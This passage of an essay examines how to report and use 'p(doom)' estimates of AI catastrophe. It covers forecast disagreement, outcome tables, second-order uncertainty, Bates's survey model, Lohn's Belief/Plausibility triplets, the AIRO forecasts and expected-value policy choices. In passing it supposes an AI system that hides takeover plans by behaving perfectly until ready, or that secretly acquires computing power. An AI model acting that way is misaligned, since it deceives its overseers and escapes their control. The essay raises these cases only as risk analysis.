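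To explain why Dana and Eli would start so far apart, the post treats a worldview as a programming language. Ideal reasoners give more credence to simpler theories, and a theory is simple if a short program can express it. Each extra bit of length halves the theory's starting probability. If the dangerous theory is ten bits shorter than the safe one in Dana's language, and the two are equally long in Eli's, Dana's starting odds on the dangerous theory will be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as high as Eli's.

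The post borrows its two worldviews from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, but they aren't meant to represent everything the two men think. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die without AGI. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an approaching asteroid because it promises immortality.

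New evidence can even push such people further apart. Suppose an AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. Someone with the asteroid in mind may conclude that AI is getting out of control faster than expected and raise their estimate, while someone with the surgery in mind may lower theirs because they expect the scare to prompt regulators to act.

Another argument in the post is that no one can confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's prospects by watching for a limited time, because humanity might recover later. Any workable test therefore needs a stopping rule, and two people who choose different rules are estimating the probability of different events. This is a problem for the broad definition of existential catastrophe, but not for a question such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

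The post overstates how little people can learn from survival when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not make the two sides agree. If the risk of extinction were a constant 10% per decade, humanity would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting that long, so a thousand safe years would all but refute that estimate. The post's argument works better for theories in which AI is harmless until it passes a certain level of ability, because both sides expect safe years below that level.

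### Non-canonical does not mean meaningless

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the more radical complaint that p(doom) has no content. It contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to show that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his sums. But if someone's p(doom) is 30%, neither a good future nor a bad one would show that the person was wrong, because the estimate allows for both. The institute concludes that the number describes only the speaker's state of mind.

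On the non-canonical view, Dana's 81% is a claim about the world that follows correctly from her assumptions and the evidence, but Eli has no reason to adopt it unless he shares those assumptions. People still can't pick any number they like, because the post proves that the gap between two ideal reasoners can't exceed a limit set by how hard it is to translate one worldview into the other. In practice this limit may exclude very little. The post doesn't calculate it for any real pair of people, and a limit of 20 bits would allow their odds to differ by a factor of a million.

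A minister who accepted the Cosmos Institute's view would disregard Dana's number. One who accepted the non-canonical view would ask what she assumes, and would treat the gap between her estimate and Eli's, 10% to 81%, as the range the evidence leaves open. Evidence theory has two numbers for reporting this kind of gap, called Belief and Plausibility.

### Would words be any better?

Defenders of p(doom) reply that people who say "unlikely" or "a serious risk" are making the same judgement as those who give a percentage, but hiding it. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer words. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but they admire it for being blunt and giving no number.

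The defenders are right that the statement needs as much justification as a number would, since nobody would call something a global priority if they thought its chance was one in a trillion. Their reply shows that using words doesn't avoid the problem of grounding, but it doesn't justify the number. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about how people react, as the response to Hubinger's "more than 10%" showed.

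### Deciding without a number

A second reply is that governments have to decide something. If a minister refuses to estimate the risk and lets companies carry on, the country bears whatever risk there is.

The Cosmos Institute answers that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and commit to a stronger response if observable harm passes a set limit. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests a way to make that commitment. A funder could promise $100 million for defences once an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and could release money earlier if a trusted forecast of such an attack reached 5% or 50%. A funder who doubted that such an attack would ever happen could still agree, since they would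 expect to pay nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible when such policies are enough, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to allow or ban superintelligence, because no policy can do both. Waiting for observable harm to trigger a policy also fails if the first such harm is a catastrophe that leaves no chance to respond.

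They oppose restrictions on AI development and claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected, with good reason, that it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise a risk that nobody can estimate, and that governments should presumably also want policies that work if the risk is high. Their remaining argument against restrictions is the principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of a ban can appeal to much the same principle on behalf of people who never agreed to let a company risk their lives.

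In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) works through the issue as a newcomer and admits that he had avoided it. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, though he was less worried and didn't know how worried he ought to be. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

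He uses the 30% to work out what a belief would commit him to, not as his own estimate. He also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, since 0.1% of the world's population is a little over eight million. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how anyone could know that mathematicians can do this. The calculation provides no way to know, but it does show how small an effect would justify the work.

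Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. He sorts the debate into layers, with the arguments that occur to everyone at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. In January 2025 he told Yudkowsky that an AI could only want to kill people if it had wants. He now places his arguments from that time in the bottom layer. A reader can follow this change of mind and judge whether it was reasonable, which would be impossible from two percentages alone.

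### Consistency and accountability

Defenders also point out that people can check numbers against each other. *probability of ai caused disaster* compares a forecast of 80% for an AI disaster causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage with one of 25% for a disaster causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which leaves 55% for a disaster that reaches only the smaller threshold. If the larger disaster had been given the higher probability, at least one forecast would have been wrong, because every disaster that reaches the larger threshold also reaches the smaller. Readers couldn't detect that mistake if the forecasts were "likely" and "quite possible".

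This check partly answers the Cosmos Institute's objection, since it can show that a set of probabilities is wrong before anything happens. But Dana's and Eli's probabilities are both consistent, so we can't use the check to choose between them.

Accountability is a stronger argument for numerical forecasts in general than for p(doom). Harford explains that Tetlock found many experts too vague to be held accountable. A warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, for example, has no deadline and doesn't define a crisis. Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a date and wait. Harford notes that this is not fully satisfactory when the event is everyone's death.

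### Scoring the smaller disasters

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Tetlock helped to create, partly gets around this by forecasting losses of many sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced it in September 2026. AIRO publishes the median forecast of four leading AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models update their forecasts every week after searching the web, and give short reasons and their main sources.

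AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. On 10 September 2026 it gave these probabilities:

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

A few months earlier, the institute's panel of human experts had given lower figures on similar questions, putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The four models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

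AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misbehaving AI systems. Each threshold can be reached through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, so $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths. Some of these losses may well happen within a few years, which would let researchers score the forecasts.

Other experts have made forecasts that will soon be testable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts who assessed 24 risks from AI, assuming that no one would take extra precautions. For 18 of the risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. That is far higher than AIRO's 0.47%, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. It could also mean a global collapse of democracy, which would be harder to score.

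If forecasters predicted smaller disasters accurately, that would be some reason to take their forecasts of larger ones seriously. The reason is stronger if small and large disasters have the same causes. Data on small asteroids helps us predict large ones because the same physics governs both. With AI, frequent cyberattacks might show that defences are weak in general. But a system that planned to take over might behave perfectly until it was ready, in which case a decade without incidents would not show that the risk was low.

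Forecasts made by AI call for caution for other reasons too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of human researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. The models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. AIRO's models do their own research, but they can find the same published estimates online, so their agreement is not four independent pieces of evidence. Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the danger, but price is only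 a rough guide to ability.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Policymakers most need help with conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy, but AI forecasters did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year, and it did.

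Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on technical, political and cultural developments, and skill at forecasting one question about AI may not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions for 2026 and finds that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

One proponent of the non-canonical argument recommends looking for warning signs instead of refining p(doom). Dana and Eli might agree that an AI system would secretly acquire $100 million worth of computing power before any takeover. They would also have to agree in advance that seeing this should raise both their estimates, so that neither could later explain it away. The Forecasting Research Institute spent 2022 and 2023 developing a method for finding questions about such signs, called "conditional trees", and tested it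 in interviews with 24 people. The institute expected such questions to narrow the gap between the sceptics and worriers in its 2023 project only a little, so progress may be slow.

### Does an outcome distribution escape these objections?

No reference class or tested model supports Maya's 10% for extinction or the figures in the other three rows of her table. Since the four figures must add up to 100%, she had to make three separate guesses instead of the one needed for a p(doom). A minister who wanted to justify a policy with the whole table would have to explain all three. The table may also look more like the output of a model than "10%" does. Survey respondents' figures can also shift depending on which rows the table includes.

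Probabilities assigned to good outcomes deserve as much suspicion as those assigned to bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor demand evidence mainly from people who want restrictions, but someone who opposes restrictions because they think AI will probably bring great prosperity is also relying on a forecast with no precedent to support it. A distribution states that forecast so that others can question it, while a single p(doom) leaves it out.

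Maya could improve the table by replacing "mixed" with outcomes that readers can check by a set date, such as AI incidents that kill more than a million people by 2035, or a doubling of average incomes. Her record on those rows would give readers some idea of how well she understands where AI is heading. Her 10% for extinction would still depend on her assumptions about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

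## How can uncertainty about the number itself be reported?

Maya can admit this weakness when she reports her estimate. She might say that she puts extinction at 10%, but that more thought could move her anywhere from 2% to 30%. That range expresses second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the probability should be.

Readers can easily confuse this with an outcome distribution, because both can take the form of a list of percentages that add up to 100%. Suppose Maya gives these weights to three possible figures:

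| Possible probability of extinction | Weight Maya gives it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% |

All three rows concern the same event, extinction, whereas each row of Maya's earlier table covered a different outcome for humanity. The bottom row means that she sees a 20% chance that 30% is the right probability of extinction. It doesn't mean that 30% of people will die, or that some outcome other than extinction has a 20% chance of happening.

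Both tables give a 10% probability of extinction, since 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. But a reader can't work out either table from the other, because only the old one covers whether the survivors would thrive, and only the new one shows how firmly Maya holds her 10%.

### How a probability can be uncertain

People who are unsure of a probability can give a probability to each of its possible values. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013), written for a 1987 workshop, compares an ordinary coin with one that a dishonest gambler minted in a basement. Most people would give both coins a 50% chance of landing heads, but would feel surer about the ordinary one. Perhaps there is an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance that it does so 40% of the time. The average is still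 50%. For Pearl, people are unsure of a probability when they know of something that may well be true and would substantially change their estimate.

His other example is a football fan who gives a team a 53% chance of winning. The fan would say 70% if the star player avoids suspension, the field is dry and the players are promised a bonus, but only 40% if none of these happens. If the fan then learns that the star will play but rain is likely, the estimate rises only to 56%. The lowest it could now fall is 50% rather than 40%, so the fan is surer of the estimate even though it has hardly changed.

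A p(doom) can depend on rival theories in the same way. One writer imagines Harriet, who gives 5% to the theory that superintelligence is unstoppable and almost certain to kill everyone. She gives 70% to the theory that smaller accidents will prompt effective rules, leaving a 1% chance of doom, and 25% to the theory that AI is mostly hype and the risk is close to zero. Her p(doom) is about 5% + 0.7% = 5.7%. Nearly nine tenths of it comes from the theory she considers least likely, so an argument that made superintelligence seem easier to stop could lower her total a lot, while news about better security at biological laboratories might halve the 1% and lower the total only to 5.35%.

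### When several things have to go wrong

Uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe can become very lopsided when the catastrophe requires several steps. Suppose that three steps must all happen, and that Maya thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Suppose also that learning the probability of one step would not change her view of the others.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Probability of catastrophe | Chance of this case |
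|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1/8 |
| One | 0.9% | 3/8 |
| Two | 8.1% | 3/8 |
| Three | 72.9% | 1/8 |

The mean probability across the eight equally likely cases is (0.1% + 3 × 0.9% + 3 × 8.1% + 72.9%) ÷ 8 = 12.5%, but the probability is under 1% in four of them. Almost three quarters of the mean comes from the worst case alone.

The mean changes if the three uncertainties are correlated. For example, every step might depend on whether AI companies take safety seriously, so that the three probabilities are either all 10% or all 90%. The probability of catastrophe is then equally likely to be 0.1% or 72.9%, and the mean is 36.5%. Half of the cases are still under 1%, but the mean has nearly tripled.

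### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied this kind of reasoning to people's actual opinions in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates wrote the essay in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from AGI. The fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to make it rethink its plans.

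Bates adapted a six-step model from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Bates dropped Carlsmith's first step, that advanced AI becomes possible to build, and asked people to assume that someone had invented AGI. The 42 respondents estimated the probability of each remaining step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

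| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| AI with the intended goals is much harder to build than attractive AI without them | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

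Bates added the third step, which is not in Carlsmith's model, because the contest asked only about AI that escapes human control. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasters. For each one, a computer separately picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why astronomers see no alien civilisations.

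About half of the results were under 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the headline estimate. Many of the results are low because the answers are multiplied together, so a high answer can't make up for a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% for the last step wouldn't raise that.

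The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, Bates converted each result to odds, averaged the logarithms of those odds and converted the average back to a probability. In the three-step example, this method gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%. The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 results is about 9.7%.

Bates's own results imply an overall risk higher than 1.6%. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

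Taking uncertainty into account does not explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% either. The averages in the table are geometric means of odds, which give a lot of weight to answers close to 100%. With an ordinary average for each step, the six multiply to about 9.7%, the same as the ordinary mean of the simulations. The simulation therefore shows how widely the results vary without changing the mean.

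The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining different people's forecasts of one event, since it has often produced accurate forecasts. But each of Bates's imaginary forecasters combined answers from different people. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the ordinary mean was about 17%, probably because people pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. Bates had listed this as a major weakness, calling the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. The headline figure also rose to about 7% when Bates left out the most extreme answers.

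Critics also objected to the assumption that catastrophe requires a chain of events. If survival requires the chain instead, the same arithmetic can put the risk above the mean in most cases, rather than below it. Suppose that three things must all go right for humanity to survive, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The mean risk of catastrophe is then 87.5%, but in half of the cases the risk is above 99%.

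### When the mean is enough

The main objection to reporting a spread is that many decisions don't need one. *Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 2013), also from the 1987 workshop, shows that people who choose the option with the highest expected value need only the mean. If they bet using any other figure, an opponent could offer them a set of bets that was sure to lose them money overall.

For example, suppose a bet pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. Your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the mean is 25%. The expected gain is 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5, so the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only 9%, at which the bet would have an expected loss of $11. Someone who used it would turn down bets like this one, which make money on average.

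A government that had to choose today between allowing and banning AGI, and could never revise its choice, would be in the same position. If it decided by expected value, it would have the same reason to act on a firm 12.5% as on the mean of the three-step example.

### When the spread matters

The spread is useful if someone can learn more before acting. Bates compares AI risk to the fire risk of a house in an area where a bad electrician called Smith wired some of the homes. Smith's houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. If there is an 18% chance that Smith wired the house, its overall risk of catching fire in a year is about 10%.

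Suppose, to put prices on it, that a fire would cost the owner $300,000, and that new wiring costs $20,000 and would reduce the risk in Smith's houses to 1%. The owner's expected costs over the next year are:

- about $29,000 if the owner does nothing
- $23,000 if the owner replaces the wiring without asking who did it
- about $6,600 if the owner asks first, and replaces the wiring only if it was Smith's

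The 10% figure is enough for the owner to choose between doing nothing and replacing the wiring. But the owner has to know about the spread to see that a phone call could save more than $16,000. If every house in the area had the same 10% risk, there would be no point in making the call.

Bates therefore recommends spending more to find out whether AI risk is high or low, and preparing a strategy for each case. If the risk is high, it may be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI. If it is low, governments could treat AGI more like natural pandemics.

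This advice depends on what the spread represents, because people can produce almost any spread from the same mean. Pearl credits the point to the statistician Bruno de Finetti and illustrates it with a hidden bell that rings if a coin lands heads. After you listen for the bell, your probability of heads will be 0% or 100%. You could describe your present estimate as very uncertain for that reason, but the bell gives you no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Maya could likewise say that the true probability of extinction is either 0% or 100%, with a 10% chance that it is 100%, which would be consistent with her estimate but wouldn't help anyone.

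To make a spread useful, Maya has to say what it depends on, whether anyone could find that out in time, and whether anyone could change it. Suppose she thinks there is a three-in-four chance that making AGI safe is hopeless. If the reason is a fixed technical obstacle, safety research may be nearly worthless. But if the reason is that too many careless companies will be able to build AGI, governments might still limit who can.

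### Ranges and resilience

Many people report their uncertainty as a range, but a listener can't tell from the range alone what they are uncertain about. Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% could mean that he would be surprised if careful study led him to a figure outside that range. It could also mean that the risk is 10% if companies are careful and 25% if they aren't. In that case he might be quite sure of both figures but uncertain about what companies will do.

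A range also doesn't show the mean. The probabilities in the three-step example run from 0.1% to 72.9%, and their midpoint is 36.5%, almost three times the mean of 12.5%. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) explains that a decision-maker who has only an interval for a probability can calculate only an interval for each option's expected value. If a safety measure is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5%, a range of 2% to 30% doesn't settle the decision. Weighting the figures within the range would settle it, but a small error in the weights could change the decision, just as a small error in the original probability could.

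A forecaster can also give one number and say how much it would change with more work or new evidence. Forecasters call this the estimate's resilience. Maya could say, "10%, but if I studied this for a month, I'd expect to end up about six points higher or lower."

Her present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold next month, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she says 10% now and thinks she is equally likely to say 4% or 16% next month, she is consistent. If she expects to say 15% next month whatever she finds, she should say 15% now.

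Stating an estimate's resilience also lets people give precise figures without seeming to know more than they do. Someone who hears "12.4%" may assume the speaker is an expert. Rounding to "about 10%" avoids this, but loses information and doesn't show whether "about" means within one point or within twenty. The speaker can instead keep the 12.4% and add that another five hours of work would probably move it by six points.

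Two identical estimates can justify different actions if one is more resilient, meaning less likely to change with new information. Pearl borrows the example of a specialist who gives a new patient a 10% chance of stomach cancer because that is the usual rate at the clinic. The specialist would normally ask many questions before recommending an uncomfortable examination. If the estimate is still 10% after the patient answers, the examination may now be reasonable.

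But an estimate can stay the same for bad reasons. If the patient refuses to answer questions, the specialist can be sure that questioning won't change the 10%, but has no more reason to trust it. Many p(doom)s may be stable in this way. Dana's 81% stayed the same through years of impressive products, but not because she had strong evidence for it. A speaker who calls an estimate resilient should say whether it has survived a serious attempt to change it.

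People also confuse resilience with how well a forecaster can explain a number to others. The forum post *disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* calls the latter "legibility" and distinguishes both from the best estimate itself. For example, a p(doom) calculated in a spreadsheet that anyone can check might be very legible but change completely the following week.

No statement of uncertainty about the number can cover everything. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of doom: uncertainty about the options and uncertainty about the set of possible states of the world. If there is a fourth theory that nobody has thought of yet, Harriet's spread won't include its effect.

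### Belief and Plausibility

Some critics think that even a spread of probabilities claims too much knowledge. One of them imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist for the chance that our universe is a simulation whose makers will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea, but the journalist insists on numbers, so the cosmologist divides the possible probabilities into 100 ranges, the lowest between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹ and the highest between 10% and 100%, and gives each a weight of 1%.

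The newspaper reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. This horrifies the cosmologist, who meant only "I don't know". The figure is the correct mean, and about nine tenths of it comes from the top range.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting ignorance separately. He starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

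- You know that one side has a star, so you can be 1/6 certain that the die will land on a star.
- Two sides can't produce a star, so the most you could say for a star is 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the probability as 1/3.

In evidence theory, the 1/6 is the Belief in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it. The 4/6 is its Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had seen them all, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

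Lohn writes an expert's view of a catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1, where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I. To get a probability, Lohn divides C by C + N, which leaves out ignorance.

| Example | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die landing on a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 67% | 33% |
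| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 99.7% | 25% |
| Possible sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Possible concerned experts | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 25% |

The two experts in the middle of the table would both report a p(doom) of 25%. One has strong evidence and thinks it mostly points to safety, while the other has almost no evidence either way and can rule out very little. A policymaker would have more reason to commission research after hearing from the second expert than after hearing from the first.

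The last two rows concern the sceptics and worriers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, whose initial probabilities differed by a factor of 250. Lohn points out that the two groups could still have had the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then have disagreed about the evidence against it and about how much they didn't know.

This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks the participants' arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ, since the concerned group cited past extinctions, which are evidence for catastrophe, and the sceptics cited slow change, which is evidence against it.

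### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine the views of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the remainder is all ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], meaning both experts have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. The chance that neither expert's evidence is reliable is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The combined Plausibility is 1 because there is no evidence against catastrophe.

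If the remainder is all evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst then multiplies the experts' figures to see how far they agree:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.03 and 0.68 by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The 0.042 for catastrophe is lower than either expert's figure because each expert supplies separate, strong evidence that there will be no catastrophe.

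If an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, the triplets from the previous calculation become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
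| The same, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

If one expert says "15%" and another says "20%", their combined Belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the analyst's choices. The analyst could avoid some of these choices by asking the experts what they meant.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers and each other's estimates. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. For the experts who are 30% reliable, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between their individual figures of 4.5% and 6%.

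### Problems with the triplets

Lohn's formula for turning a triplet into a probability, p = C ÷ (C + N), fails when there is no evidence against catastrophe. In one of his own examples, an expert is 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, or [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The formula gives this expert a p(doom) of 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 100%. An expert with very little evidence of catastrophe, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would also get 100%. For a completely ignorant expert, [0, 0, 1], the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

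Lohn partly avoids the problem by suggesting that experts who say "25%" may be reporting a Belief, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75], and mistakenly calling it a probability. But an analyst who put that triplet into the formula would report that doom was certain.

The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in evidence when ignorance is high. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 25%, but reducing N from 0.003 to 0.001 raises the answer to 50%. Few experts could reliably tell such small amounts apart. A common alternative splits ignorance equally between the two sides, so that p = C + I ÷ 2. This gives 60% for [0.2, 0, 0.8] and about 50% for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The two formulas agree when there is no ignorance, but Lohn's main argument is that we are mostly ignorant about AI.

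Pearl raised a different objection to evidence theory. He imagined a faulty machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails and 2% fair. Someone who knew this would give a new coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Belief and Plausibility would both be 50%, because the person knows how the machine behaves. Yet the estimate is not resilient, since a single toss would move it to about 99% or 1%. One head and one tail would prove the coin fair, and the 50% would then be firm. The gap between Belief and Plausibility therefore doesn't show how far new evidence would move an estimate.

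Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining evidence can give varied and even paradoxical results, and that no rule is always best. He also accepts that experts who give a Belief or a Plausibility are still trying "to quantify the unknowable". Their answers could be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice estimating, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claim. Lohn's main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

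His practical proposal, which doesn't require the formula, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Maya could answer that she puts extinction at 10%, with weak evidence for it and only slightly better evidence against it.

Lohn expects that high ignorance may lead to "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and push governments towards stronger action. A minister could reasonably act because nobody can rule out a catastrophe. But if an adviser reports that extinction is "99.7% plausible", the minister would need to know that the expert behind that figure could have a p(doom) of 25%.

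## When does a decision need more than the probability of catastrophe?

A minister who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to choose a policy. The usual method is to compare expected values: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. If p is the probability of doom, V(doom) is the value of doom, and V(rest) is the average value of everything else that could happen, then

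EV = p·V(doom) + (1 − p)·V(rest).

A p(doom) gives only one of the three numbers on the right. That is still enough to rank two policies if they cost the same and neither changes V(doom) or V(rest), because the policy with the lower p then has the higher expected value. Two ways of protecting the same laboratory from thieves might meet these conditions, but a ban on superintelligence and a subsidy for safety research don't, because the ban would also prevent any good superintelligence might do.

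### Two forecasts with the same p(doom)

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow superintelligence, and two advisers forecast what will happen if it does. The government scores each outcome on a scale where 0 means little change from today. (All the figures are invented.)

| Outcome | Value | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | −100 | 10% | 10% |
| Lasting dictatorship | −60 | 20% | 0% |
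| Little change | 0 | 60% | 30% |
| Very good future | +100 | 10% | 60% |

- Forecast A: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−60) + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = −12
- Forecast B: 0.1 × (−100) + 0 × (−60) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = +50

If "doom" means extinction, both advisers would report a p(doom) of 10%. But if a ban would leave the world much as it is, with a value of 0, the government should ban superintelligence if it believes A and allow it if it believes B.

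Now suppose the government scores extinction at −1,000, perhaps because it decides to count future generations. The expected values fall to −102 on forecast A and −40 on forecast B, so a ban is better on either forecast, even though the advisers' probabilities haven't changed. B is still 62 points better than A, but the government is choosing between superintelligence and a ban, and on forecast B the ban becomes the better choice once extinction scores below −600.

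Neither forecast determines whether the government should count extinction as −100 or −1,000. Two people can accept the same distribution and disagree about what to do because they value the outcomes differently. The distribution lets each of them apply their own values, which they can't do with "10%" alone.

Sometimes the policy with the lowest p(doom) is the worse choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, imagines a world in which small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a future without it is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected values are:

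- without a world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- with a world government: 1 × 95 = 95

The world government gains 1 point by preventing extinction and loses 5 by making survival worse. A comparison of p(doom)s would include only the gain. The choice again depends on how the outcomes are scored, since anyone who scored extinction below −400 would still want the world government.

### Different futures behind the same 20%

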